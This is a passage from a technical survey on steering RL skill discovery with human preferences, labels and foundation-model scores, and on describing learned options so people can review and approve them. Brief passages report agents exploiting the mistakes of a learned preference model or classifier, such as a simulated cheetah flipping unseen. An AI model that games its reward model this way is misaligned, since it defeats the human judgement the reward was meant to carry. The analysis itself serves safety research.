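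2. The agent acts for an episode with that code as an input.
3. A classifier $q(z \mid s)$ learns to guess the code from the states the agent visited.
4. The policy learns from a reward that is high wherever the classifier guesses correctly.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, give the reward as

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

With four equally likely codes, $-\log p(z)$ is 1.39. Suppose the agent is acting on code 3 and enters a corner that it visits only under that code. The classifier gives code 3 a probability of 0.9, and the reward is $-0.11 + 1.39 = 1.28$. In the starting cell, which the agent occupies under every code, the classifier can do no better than give each code 0.25, so the reward is 0. If the agent enters a corner that it usually visits under code 1, the classifier might give code 3 only 0.05, for a reward of $-3.00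 + 1.39 = -1.61$. Training therefore separates the four behaviours until each occupies its own region. On average, the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between states and codes, which measures how much an observer learns about the code from seeing a state.

Once someone fixes $z$, the policy can serve as the policy of an option, usually with a default initiation set and termination condition.

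The classifier can also separate codes by tiny differences. A robot that stands still with a bent knee under one code and a straight knee under another earns nearly the full reward. METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine published in 2023, addresses this by rewarding distance. A neural network $\phi$ turns each state into a vector with as many dimensions as $z$. As Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, set out the method, the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

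$$r = \bigl(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\bigr)^\top z, \qquad \text{with } \|\phi(s) - \phi(s')\| \le 1 \text{ for states one step apart.}$$

If $z = (1, 0)$ and a step changes $\phi$ by $(0.8, 0.6)$, the agent earns 0.8. The same step earns 0.6 under $z = (0, 1)$ and $-0.8$ under $z = (-1, 0)$. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward is how far $\phi$ has moved in the direction of $z$. Because one step can change $\phi$ by at most 1, two states can be far apart in $\phi$ only if getting from one to the other takes many steps. Standing still with a bent knee now earns nothing. An eigenoption's reward is also a change in a learned number, but METRA's codes can point in any direction.

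### The rolling cheetah

Neither reward contains a term for damage. Yang and colleagues trained METRA on the cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, using only camera images. The robot learned to roll in all directions, which could damage a real machine, and it flipped over in more than 70 percent of evaluation episodes. METRA's reward depends on how far the robot gets in $\phi$, so a robot that rolls a long way left can earn as much as one that runs there.

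The diversity objective can reward harm directly, so better training would not help. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) tested LSD, an earlier distance-based method, in a round room with four hazardous patches. LSD's skills covered the entire room, including the patches, because an agent that avoids part of the room has less space for diverse skills.

### Preferences over pairs of trajectories

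One way to add human judgement is to show a person two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. A neural network then learns a reward $\hat r$ that explains the answers. The standard assumption is that a person prefers stretch 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of $\hat r$ over the two stretches. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the first stretch 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until such predictions match the answers.

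Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP), the 2023 method, rescales the learned reward $\hat r$ to run from 0 to 1, keeps the region of states that score at least a threshold $\beta$, and divides that region among a finite number of codes. The agent then learns to reach each code's part of the region. In a square room where the preferred states were in the top right corner, all the skills headed for that corner, while the skills from an unsteered version spread over the whole room. Hussonnois and colleagues assumed in this demonstration that the agent had already seen the entire room and that the reward was known exactly.

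They also tried a simulated cheetah meant to move backwards. With raw joint positions and velocities as input, the cheetah learned nothing relevant. It learned to go backwards at various speeds when the algorithm measured diversity on the last hidden layer of the preference network, which had learned the features relevant to the preferences. Speeds varied most at an intermediate threshold of 0.5. A formula supplied all the preferences in these experiments, so they tested CDP with a consistent judge rather than with people.

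A region specifies where a skill should go but not how it gets there. When the same researchers tested CDP in the room with hazards, it found safe goals but reached some of them through the hazardous patches. Human-Aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), their 2025 method, therefore scores behaviour along the whole path by adding the preference reward to the diversity reward at every step:

$$r = \alpha\, \hat r(s,a) + \bigl(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\bigr)^\top z.$$

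The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two, and the main experiments used 0.2. Training begins with diversity alone, because the preference network would learn very little from comparisons between two random movements. The simulated judge then made ten rounds of comparisons, with 128 per round in the small room and 280 per round in a more realistic simulator with five kinds of robot.

To test whether the skills were useful, Hussonnois and colleagues trained a higher-level policy to reach random goals in the small room by choosing among the codes. They gave it no information about the hazards. The table shows averages over 1,000 goals; cost measures contact with the hazards.

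| Source of the skills | Goals reached | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD, no human input | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Task first, then diversity, with learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| Task first, then diversity, with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD cut the cost by 44 percent compared with LSD while reaching almost as many goals. A method that optimizes for preferences before it diversifies skills had the lowest cost, but its agent missed nearly a third of its goals. The higher-level policy in this test picked a new skill code at every step, so it used the skills as primitive actions rather than macros. A reviewer who had approved those codes by watching full 75-step paths would have seen little of the agent's later behavior.

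In the robot simulator, the results depended on the robot's body. HaSD balanced coverage and safety better than LSD for the simplest robot and the racing car. LSD barely learned to move the ordinary car and both four-legged robots, so what HaSD learned with them came mostly from the preferences. In a second room, where the judge favoured pushing a box far from its starting point, HaSD moved the box over more of the floor than LSD with every robot.

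The number of labels mattered. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD's skills in the small room were about as well aligned as LSD's, so the human input had added almost nothing. The researchers also gave 1,400 real answers themselves, which took an hour, or under three seconds each. They were fast because they already knew the task well and each stretch appeared as a line on a map. Comparing films of a walking robot would take longer. When a preference network trained on these answers served as the judge, the resulting skills were about as good as those from the formula, though more variable.

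### Labels for kinds of behaviour

Preferences put all behaviour on one scale. If a robot should learn to run, jump and kick, comparing a good run with a good kick isn't useful. In April 2026, the same three researchers replaced comparisons with labels in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026). A person sees one short stretch of behaviour and either marks it irrelevant or names its category. Their method, SRSD, trains a predictor on these labels. Each code consists of a list of continuous numbers and a marker for one category. The agent receives more reward when the predictor assigns its behaviour to the category in its code.

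They also calculated how often a randomly drawn question is informative. Let $p$ be the chance that a stretch is irrelevant and $n$ the number of relevant categories, all equally common. A label is informative with probability $1 - p$, whatever $n$ is. For comparisons, they assumed that each question concerns one category chosen beforehand, and that it helps only if the first stretch belongs to that category and the second does not:

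$$P = \frac{1-p}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{n}\right).$$

With $p = 0.5$ and four categories, a label is informative half the time and a comparison 11 percent of the time. With 16 categories, the comparison falls to 3 percent. The formula somewhat understates how often comparisons are informative, because either stretch could be the one that belongs to the category. Counting both orders doubles the figures, but they still shrink as the number of categories grows.

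The experiments support this. In a round room with 2 to 16 target sectors, HaSD covered the sectors much less well once there were four or more, while SRSD covered them fairly evenly. Hussonnois and colleagues then tested four simulated robots with four tasks each, using 1,400 simulated labels and five training runs. After brief further training on each task, SRSD was more likely than not to beat every rival. Before that training, its lead over HaSD was too small to be sure of. A reviewer sees skills before any such training, since it would make them new candidates.

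Even 40 labels gave better results than a comparable method with no human input. This is partly because a filter discards stretches of behaviour that the predictor classifies as irrelevant before people see them. With random selection, only 2 percent of the labels for one robot and 15 percent for another went to relevant behaviour. The filter raised the share above half for every robot. It suits approval quite well, because people review the behaviour that the predictor rates as acceptable, where a mistake could let a bad skill through.

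In a test with real people, the researchers again did the labeling themselves, giving 400 labels in about 20 minutes for a room with four sectors. The skills looked much like those learned from simulated labels, but the human and simulated labels disagreed 30 percent of the time, partly because people often accepted a path that ended just outside the target sector, while the formula rejected it. Someone approving a macro for a robot near a staircase would want to know whether the looser human standard or the formula had shaped it.

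SRSD's cheetah learned to run forward and to do backflips, since both were wanted categories. Yang and colleagues treated the flip as a fault, but here it was a success. A label such as "backflip" describes a behaviour but doesn't establish whether it is acceptable, which depends on the robot and its job.

### Scores from foundation models

Yang and colleagues reduced the human input to a sentence or two. Their method, FoG, published in October 2025, multiplies METRA's reward by a score $f(s')$ for the state the agent reaches:

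$$r = f(s')\,\bigl(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\bigr)^\top z.$$

The score is 1 in a desirable state and a smaller number, usually 0, in an undesirable one, so a cheetah on its back gets no reward for travelling. The score comes from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data. If the agent receives numerical readings, ChatGPT or Claude writes a short program that computes the score, for example by checking whether the robot has tilted more than 90 degrees. If the agent receives images, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, compares each image with two sentences, one describing a robot standing normally and the other a robot flipping over. A reviewer can read the program in a minute but can't inspect CLIP's judgement in the same way.

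In the image-based cheetah test, with three training runs per method, FoG flipped least and covered about as much ground as METRA. It also kept a simulated ant out of the southern half of a plane. In an image-based version where the colour of the ground marked forbidden areas, FoG clearly favoured the safe side. A hand-written score did better still, as expected for a rule as simple as a boundary on a map. The foundation model is more useful for qualities that are hard to write down. When FoG trained a simulated humanoid to look "twisted", ten people compared its skills with METRA's and chose FoG's 90 percent of the time.

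The score can also be too strict. A four-legged robot with a score of 0 for flipping still flipped in nearly 20 percent of episodes and hardly left its starting point. When the researchers raised the score for flipped states to 0.1, it stopped flipping and explored much more, apparently because some reward in bad states helped it learn to get out of them. Combining two preferences was harder, and the cheetah learned not to flip but kept entering the area it was supposed to avoid. FoG also scores one state at a time, so it can miss harm that depends on the sequence of states, such as when a robot reaches a good posture by slamming into a wall.

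One of the comparison methods, DoDont by Kim and colleagues, trains a classifier on videos of what to do and what not to do. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on eight videos until it was more than 97 percent accurate. The cheetah still flipped in over 35 percent of episodes, because the classifier had learned to rely on the colour of the ground and gave high scores to flips it had not seen before. Kim and colleagues had avoided this in their own experiments by using plain ground and giving the agent numerical readings.

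### A penalty on unpredictable outcomes

An older approach asks people for nothing. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, built on the option-critic, an algorithm that learns options and the policy over them together from the task reward. They penalized surprise, which they measured with the temporal-difference error $\delta$: the reward received, plus the discounted value of what comes next, minus the value the agent had predicted. The agent maximizes

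$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Q(s_0, o_0) - \psi\, \delta^2\,\bigr],$$

where $s_0$ and $o_0$ are the first state and option of an episode and $\psi$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The test was a four-room grid with a patch of ice. A step onto the ice gave a random reward between −15 and 15, which averages 0, the same as ordinary floor. An agent that only maximizes average reward therefore has no reason to avoid the ice. But the variance of this reward is 75, so with $\psi = 0.05$ the penalty for stepping onto the ice is about 3.75, compared with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal. Over 200 trials of 600 episodes, the agent with this penalty had less variable returns and learned routes around the ice.

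Jain and colleagues also tried three Atari games, with four options and 100 test games per agent. The best penalty raised the average score from 2,285 to 2,711 in *Ms. Pac-Man* and from 761 to 925 in *Amidar*. The rise in *Q\*bert*, from 16,881 to 17,642, is about one standard error and could be chance. Too strong a penalty ruined play, and with $\psi = 0.25$ the *Q\*bert* score fell to 298.

A penalty on surprise is not enough for approving macros, because a harmful outcome can be predictable. A robot that breaks the same glass every time soon learns to predict the outcome perfectly, and the penalty disappears. If the task reward doesn't account for the glass either, nothing in the objective discourages breaking it. The penalty may still make review easier, since a reviewer needs fewer trial runs to learn what a predictable macro does.

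### Asking people for the options

A designer could also skip discovery and ask people what the options should be. Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz, in *Learning Options through Human Interaction* (2011), did this with ten volunteers and two games, Pac-Man and Taxi, in which a cab on a five-by-five grid fetches a passenger and delivers them to a destination. Each volunteer played one game with buttons for the primitive actions, then proposed new buttons that would make winning easier and faster. All the Pac-Man players asked for "go to the closest food", "avoid ghost" and "go to the nearest power pellet". In Taxi, 60 percent asked for "go to passenger and pickup" and the same share asked for "go to destination and dropoff".

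Six of the volunteers then taught the most popular options to the agent. For each option, they answered yes-or-no questions about which features of the game it depended on and demonstrated it from random starting positions. Decision trees learned from the demonstrations where the option may start, which actions it takes, and when it stops. About 40 demonstrations were enough for acceptable accuracy, and no volunteer needed more than about 20 minutes on average.

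The researchers compared these options with those from an automatic bottleneck method and with primitive actions.

| Game | Available actions | Planning time (s) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Primitive actions | 17.5 | −2.29 |
| Taxi | Human options | 10.5 | −4.29 |
| Taxi | Automatic options | 25.8 | −4.31 |
| Pac-Man | Primitive actions | 600 | 1,890 |
| Pac-Man | Human options | 60 | 1,790 |
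| Pac-Man | Automatic options | 120 | 1,442 |

The human options outperformed the automatic ones in both games, though in Taxi the difference in reward was negligible and the main benefit was shorter planning time. One reason is that people generalize. The automatic method produced nine options for Taxi, with a separate one for each place where a passenger might wait, while the volunteers' "go to passenger and pickup" worked for all of those places. In Pac-Man, the agent with human options earned about 95 percent as much reward as it did with primitive actions, in a tenth of the planning time.

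These options come with names, and people already want them, so they are much better candidates for approval than a numbered code. But the three Pac-Man options left out eating the ghosts after a power pellet, so the set couldn't produce the best play. They also rarely ran to completion, because an agent on its way to food has to turn back when a ghost appears. As with any interrupted option, the reviewer would also have to approve the rule for switching. And people can only propose behaviours they can think of and demonstrate. Two small games from 2011 are limited evidence of how well human suggestions would work for a robot with 21 joints to control, where discovery might find something useful that nobody would have suggested.

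### More acceptable candidates, none of them approved

Steering changes the mix of candidates, but none of the steering methods guarantees anything about a particular skill. Suppose steering cuts the share of unacceptable skills from 70 percent to 10. A reviewer looking for 20 good macros would then need to examine about 22 candidates instead of 67. But if someone admitted 20 steered skills without reviewing them, and the faults were independent, the chance that all 20 were acceptable would be $0.9^{20}$, or 12 percent.

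The preference model that guided training can score thousands of skills in seconds, but it is poorly suited to reviewing them because the agent has been searching for behaviour that this model scores highly. Some of that behaviour is good and some exploits the model's mistakes, but both kinds get high scores. A high score therefore mostly confirms that training worked. In the DoDont experiment, the classifier that missed the cheetah's flips during training would have missed them again during review.

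An independent check needs evidence the agent was not optimized against, such as new human judgements of the frozen skill. FoG's test with ten people was independent in this sense, since none of their answers were used in training. But they only chose the more twisted of two humanoids, which doesn't establish that either is fit to use.

The published results for HaSD and SRSD should be read with similar care. In most of the experiments, the same formula simulated the human answers and graded the finished skills. This is a fair test of whether the method can learn a preference from a limited number of answers, but it does not test whether the formula matches what people want. The only direct measurement of that mismatch here is the 30 percent disagreement between SRSD's simulated and human labels, and it comes from a task that only required walking to the right sector of a room.

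### What counts as one item when skills form a continuum

With four codes, a reviewer has four skills to approve. In METRA, HaSD and SRSD, however, $z$ is a list of real numbers, and every setting of it gives a slightly different policy. Yang and colleagues used four numbers for the cheetah, and SRSD used 28 continuous numbers and a four-way category marker for its walking robots. An approved set must contain specific skills, and there are three plausible ways to get them.

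**Approve sampled codes.** The reviewer picks particular values of $z$ and examines the behaviour each produces, and the agent may use only the values the reviewer approves. Each approved code is then as definite as any other option. How much the agent loses depends on the number of dimensions in $z$. If $z$ has two dimensions and the codes are directions on a circle, 16 evenly spaced codes put every direction within 11.25 degrees of an approved one, and the agent loses at most 2 percent of its progress in the direction it would otherwise have taken. With four dimensions, the same precision takes more than 600 codes. Hussonnois and colleagues sampled 1,000 to 2,000 codes to evaluate their methods, but they could plot the paths on one map of a room, and watching that many videos of a robot would take a reviewer too long.

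The reviewer can **approve a region of codes** by testing a sample and admitting everything in the region, for example all of SRSD's codes that carry the marker for "running". The region has a name, and the agent keeps fine control because it can still choose among the codes inside. But training doesn't ensure that behaviour changes gradually between tested codes, so at some value of $z$ the robot may switch from running to rolling. If 300 randomly drawn codes all behave well, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the region is bad. However, the policy over options picks whichever code earns the most reward rather than drawing codes at random, so if the bad codes include a shortcut across a hazard, the agent may use it constantly.

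One version of HaSD takes the weight $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can choose the balance between diversity and human preferences after training. At $\alpha = 0$ the preferences have no effect and the skills resemble LSD's. This version worked well at untrained values of $\alpha$ between the trained ones but failed outside their range. An approved region therefore has to fix or bound $\alpha$ as well as $z$.

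**A reviewer could approve a distilled finite set.** An algorithm can compress the continuum into a few representative skills before the review. CDP starts with a finite list of codes, and a reviewer could look first at each code's most likely destination. An algorithm could also group similar skills and train one new policy per group. This would give the reviewer a short list, but each new policy would need its own examination because it may differ from every skill it was meant to represent. A skill's destination also does not determine its route, as CDP's paths through the hazards showed. Hussonnois and colleagues used the finite list to organize learning and did not test whether it made human review easier.

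Whichever unit a reviewer chooses, the approval has to specify how many steps a code stays in force. Yang and colleagues had a higher-level policy choose a new code every 50 steps, while HaSD's higher-level policy chose one at every step, so the same code is a different macro in each case. The network must also stay frozen, because all the codes share it and further training on one can change the others.

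Sampled codes are the safest starting point when $z$ has two or three dimensions, because the reviewer examines exactly what the agent will run. With 28 dimensions, a grid would contain too many samples to review, and a distilled set looks better than a region until someone shows that behaviour doesn't change abruptly within the region.

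## Describing a candidate so that a reviewer can judge it

A frozen skill's policy is usually a neural network, whose weights a reviewer can't interpret, and its training objective does not determine how it behaves. The reviewer therefore needs a description of the behaviour itself. Researchers have developed several kinds of description, mostly so that agents could plan with their own options.

### Recordings of selected runs

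The easiest description to produce is a video. An engineer starts the frozen option in several states and records what happens. The reviewer sees the whole route, including things nobody would have thought to write down, but not the runs the engineer left out. A video can also mislead if it is recorded under conditions that differ from normal use. For example, Wayfarer's designers filmed its long journeys with termination switched off.

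Runs from random starting states give a fair picture of ordinary behaviour. To find unusual behaviour, the engineer can add the longest runs and those with the lowest reward, or show critical states, where the choice of action matters most. One way to measure this is to subtract the average value of all actions from the value of the best one. If four actions have values of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the difference is 6 and the state is worth showing. But these values depend on the reward. If the reward doesn't account for a glass on the table, the states next to the glass will seem unimportant and the film will leave them out.

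### Predicted reward and end states

Many agents already learn an option model for planning, so a reviewer can have it at almost no extra cost. Sutton and colleagues define two quantities for an option $o$ that starts in state $s$ and lasts $k$ steps:

$$r^o_s = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}\right], \qquad p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ ends in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps}).$$

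The term $r^o_s$ is the reward the agent can expect to collect while following the option, and $p^o_{ss'}$ is a number for each state in which the option might end. In the four-room grid, a doorway option started from any cell in its room can end only in one of the room's two doorways.

These numbers are more useful to a planner than to a reviewer, because discounting combines how likely an option is to end in a state with how long it takes to get there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an option that always reaches the doorway after seven steps gets $0.9^7 = 0.48$ for that doorway. So does an option that reaches it in one step 53 percent of the time and otherwise ends elsewhere. A reviewer would want to know which of the two a candidate resembles. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) uses a version that predicts end states and total reward without discounting. That version, with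 the length of the run as a separate figure, is better for review.

### Same start, same end, different route

Even without discounting, an option model leaves out the route an option takes. Suppose an agent in a three-by-three grid, where every move succeeds, starts at the bottom left, (1,1), and gets a reward of 1 on reaching the top right, (3,3). One option goes right, right, up, up. Another goes up, up, right, right, passing through the top left corner, (1,3), where walking is forbidden because the floor has just been washed. Both options take four steps and earn the same reward, so their option models are identical.

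*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) expresses option models in terms of trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions. The probability of an end state is the total probability of all trajectories that finish there, so it doesn't show which trajectories contributed to it.

Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues, in *Universal Option Models*, keep some of this lost information. They replace the expected reward with the expected occupancy of every state,

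$$u^o(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\, \mathbf{1}\{S_k = s'\}\right],$$

where $T$ is the step at which the option ends and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 whenever the agent is in $s'$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two routes now differ:

| | Right, right, up, up | Up, up, right, right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Number for the end state (3,3) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
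| Occupancy of the wet corner (1,3) | 0 | 0.81 |

An engineer can also add a penalty for the corner later, without running the option again. An option's expected reward is the sum of its occupancies, each multiplied by the reward for that state. With a penalty of 1 for leaving the corner, the second route's expected reward falls from 0.73 to −0.08. Yao and colleagues wanted this flexibility for tasks whose rewards change. In a simplified *StarCraft 2* mission, they used one set of occupancies for four game units that moved in the same way but received different rewards in enemy territory. For crossing ground forces, a battlecruiser received a reward of 1 and a worker unit received −1.

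The reviewer can draw up the list of forbidden places after the option has finished training, which is an advantage for approval. The prediction should not be discounted, because a crossing at step 30 would then appear as 0.04. Even without discounting, a long stay in 1 run out of 100 can produce the same figure as a brief visit in every run, so the probability of ever entering a forbidden place is more useful. Large environments are a harder problem. Yao and colleagues handle them by predicting totals of features instead of states, but a forbidden area without its own feature does not appear in the prediction.

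An alternative is to include the penalty in the task's reward from the beginning. The options in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) account for the original reward on the way to a hallway, whereas a shortest-path option ignores it. The expected reward then reflects penalties along the route, but only those that someone thought of before training.

### Preconditions and effects

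A planning language replaces numbers with statements. In the notation of *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a state $s$ is a set of true propositions, and an action has four lists: propositions that must be true beforehand, propositions that must be false, propositions the action makes true ($\mathit{eff}^+$) and propositions it makes false ($\mathit{eff}^-$). For an option that fetches a key, "the key is on the hook" must be true and "the hand is full" must be false. The action makes "the robot holds the key" and "the hand is full" true and "the key is on the hook" false. The state afterwards is

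$$s' = (s - \mathit{eff}^-) \cup \mathit{eff}^+.$$

A person can read such a description in seconds, but this formula treats anything the lists leave out as unchanged. If the robot knocks over a lamp while reaching for the key and no list mentions the lamp, the description wrongly implies that the lamp is still standing.

An agent can learn an option's preconditions and effects from its own runs. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, start with an agent that already has skills and construct a representation that provably suffices to evaluate sequences of them. In this approach, as described in *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022), the precondition is a classifier that estimates whether the option can run from a given state, and the effect is a probability distribution fitted to the states where the option ended. To keep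 the estimates manageable, the method assumes that an option's end state does not depend on its starting state. Where this assumption fails, the method splits the starting states into groups and describes each group separately. The split shows a reviewer that one label covers several behaviours.

*Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (2019) correctly argues that knowing when an option can run and what its result will be is necessary and sufficient for calculating whether a plan will succeed. Approval also depends on the route. The two routes across the small grid have the same precondition and effect, so a reviewer who sees only those can't tell the routes apart.

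A precondition can also be confused with a conditional effect, and *PDSketch* (2023) separates the two. If "the door is unlocked" is a precondition, the controller can run only when the door is unlocked, and the description does not specify what happens otherwise. If it is the condition of an effect, the controller can run at any time but opens the door only when it is unlocked. A reviewer needs to know which applies, because a robot with the second kind of controller may stand at a locked door and pull on the handle.

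Learned descriptions can also be wrong. In an experiment in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019), an agent had six options for lighting bulbs, one of which lit bulbs 1 and 2 together. According to the learned description, this option switched bulb 1 on and bulb 2 off. A reader who had not watched the bulbs could not have told from the description that it was wrong. The error arose because the algorithm used a decision tree to recognize the option's results, and the tree needed only bulb 1 to do so, so it left out bulb 2. A different classifier gave the right description.

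A description should therefore show how well the runs support it. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) keeps a probability distribution over possible descriptions. Suppose an option worked in 9 out of 10 attempts from some kind of state. A standard estimate of this type, with no initial preference for any success rate, puts its chance of success there at 10/12, or 83 percent. With no attempts, the estimate is 50 percent, which can be a sign that the option hasn't been tried there.

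### Asking the agent what it can reach

Methods that learn from runs often produce their own symbols, which a person then has to interpret. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) starts instead from the user's words, each with a test for whether it is true in a given state of the simulator. The algorithm doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings, because it only gives the agent states and records whether it can get from one to another.

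Their main example is a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player, Link, must defeat a monster called Ganon, take a key and leave through a door. The vocabulary has seven terms, such as "alive", "next to" and "has key". The procedure runs as follows:

1. The algorithm gives the agent random tasks and records the states it passes through.
2. It translates each state into the user's vocabulary and deletes consecutive repeats. Every remaining change becomes a candidate capability.
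3. It replaces particular objects and cells with variables and merges candidates that then match, so that defeating the monster in one cell and in another become the same capability.
4. For each word and each capability, it considers three versions of the precondition: the word must be true, must be false, or does not matter. It does the same for the effect.
5. It picks two versions and looks for a starting state and a sequence of capabilities for which they predict different results.
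6. It turns that sequence into concrete game states, called waypoints, and asks the agent whether it can get from each waypoint to the next.
7. It discards any version that the answer contradicts, and continues with the next pair.

Suppose the algorithm has not yet determined whether the monster must be alive before Link can defeat it. It gives the agent a starting state with the monster beside Link and an otherwise identical target state without the monster. The agent reaches the target, so the version that requires the monster to be dead already is false.

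Verma and colleagues proved that the finished description agrees with every recorded run and that the agent can do what it describes. The proof assumes that actions always have the same result, that the agent sees the whole state, and that the vocabulary can express the capabilities. It also assumes local connectivity, meaning that the agent can travel between any two states that look the same in the user's vocabulary. The game's vocabulary has no word for the direction Link is facing, although some keystrokes work only in certain directions, but local connectivity still holds because Link can turn round. It fails if the agent breaks a vase and the vocabulary has no word for the breakage, because the states before and after look the same but the agent cannot get back. The proof therefore does not cover irreversible damage that the vocabulary cannot express, which is the case a reviewer would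 most like it to cover.

The researchers then tested the descriptions on 108 participants, giving half of them descriptions of the keystrokes and half descriptions of six learned capabilities. Each participant saw five pairs of game states and had to identify the sequence that leads from one state to the other. After screening, 41 people remained in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. The capability group answered more questions correctly and was significantly faster on all five. Some of the speed must come from the shorter answers, since a keystroke answer could run to a dozen or so symbols.

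The capability group also chose a short summary for each description from a list of eight. Everyone chose correctly for four of the six capabilities. For "go next to door", 9 percent chose "go next to wall", and for "pick key", 16 percent chose "break key". The second mistake would matter in a review, though it is understandable, since a key vanishes from its cell whether someone picks it up or destroys it. The study supports the claim that people can understand such descriptions, but it doesn't show that they would notice a harmful one, because the participants never had to decide whether a capability was acceptable.

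A capability in this sense also differs from a macro. A capability means that some sequence of actions leads from one state to the other, and the agent may find a new sequence each time, whereas an approved macro has one fixed policy. To adapt the procedure to macros, an engineer could run the frozen option and check where it ends instead of asking about waypoints. The algorithm needed more questions for agents with fixed policies than for agents that searched for a route, because the waypoints did not always lie on the policy's path. Describing macros would probably be slower too. The original version could not handle moves that sometimes fail. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) extended the approach to chance outcomes in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, and learned descriptions with probabilities.

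### Reading the policy itself

All these descriptions leave out the policy's internal workings. A reviewer could also read the policy if it were a short program or decision tree. Existing methods can convert a trained network into either, but the result usually only approximates the network. An approval based on reading the program is sound only if the agent then runs that program instead of the network.

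Alikhasi and Lelis (2024), in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, avoid translation by extracting options from an agent's trained network. Their method works with networks whose neurons output 0 when off and a weighted sum of their inputs when on. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network reduces to one linear formula. In their illustration, a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons chooses between two actions. With one neuron on and the other off, a reviewer can see at a glance that the network favours one action when $2x_1 + x_2$ is below zero and the other when it is above zero.

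Each way of fixing some neurons and leaving the others free gives a sub-policy. A network with $d$ neurons in one hidden layer has $3^d$ sub-policies, or 9 for two neurons and 59,049 for ten. The algorithm turns each sub-policy into options by repeating it for one step, two steps and so on, up to the length of the longest recorded run. It then selects a set of options that should help the agent learn similar tasks quickly, using a score called the Levin loss. For a known solution, this is the number of steps divided by the probability that random choices would produce the solution. An eight-move solution with four available actions scores $8 \times 4^8 = 524{,}288$. If the agent gains one option that makes all eight moves, it needs only one choice out of five, and the score falls to $8 \times 5 = 40$.

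The selected options sped up learning in two grid worlds more than the alternatives that Alikhasi and Lelis tried. The score does not measure whether a person can read an option, and one with most neurons left free is nearly as opaque as the original network. Even when an option is readable, the network's record on its old task is weak evidence about it. In the network above, the rule about $2x_1 + x_2$ applied only while one neuron was on and the other off, but the option can start in any state and applies the rule everywhere, including where the original network would have used a different rule.

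### Effects that have no word

A verbal description can include only what its vocabulary can express. If the reviewer has words for doors and keys but not for scratches, an option that scratches the floor on its way to the door has the same description as one that doesn't. Verma and colleagues' procedure loses the scratch when it deletes states that look alike.

One remedy is to list every variable that changed, including any that nobody has a word for. Researchers who learn symbols from skills call this list the option's mask. In the experiment with the bulbs, the mask correctly contained both bulbs even though the description built from it was wrong, so a reviewer who compared the two would have had a reason to look again. A mask is normally computed by comparing the states before and after a run, so it misses anything that changes and changes back, such as a door that the agent opens and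 then closes. Recording changes at every step would catch these. Masks are most useful when the variables correspond to objects. For an agent that sees images, the mask would list almost every pixel, and for an Atari game it would list bits in the console's memory.

A description can also omit objects that the action affects. "Move the tray" names only the tray, but every cup on it moves too. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) addresses this with effects that apply to all objects of a certain kind, such as "everything on the tray is now in the kitchen". The agent still receives its vocabulary in advance.

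*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) lets the vocabulary grow. The robot begins with working skills but no words, and it observes only camera images and whether each attempt succeeded. A foundation model proposes sequences of skills to try. When the current description predicts that two attempts with the same skill will succeed but one fails, the system shows both to the foundation model and asks for a property that distinguishes them. It does the same when a success and a failure appear to have the same effects. The system keeps the new word only if it helps explain the attempts collected so far. Using the resulting descriptions, real robots combined their skills to solve long tasks they had not seen before.

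This is the most direct attempt at the vocabulary problem, but it only finds words that help a robot succeed. Suppose a robot pours tea correctly every time but also knocks a spoon to the floor. Because the pouring never fails, the system doesn't invent a word for the spoon's position. If a later skill has to stir the tea, it will fail, and the system may then add the word. It may never add one for a stain on the carpet, because no skill depends on it. The system also discards small groups of effects as noise. This is standard practice and sensible when the foundation model sometimes misreads an image, but if the robot breaks a cup in 1 run out of 100, the system may discard that effect too.

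The mask seems the better safeguard for a first approval when the variables have names, because nobody has to guess which changes will matter. If the agent works from images, a reviewer should see some unedited recordings along with any verbal description.

### A review sheet for one doorway option

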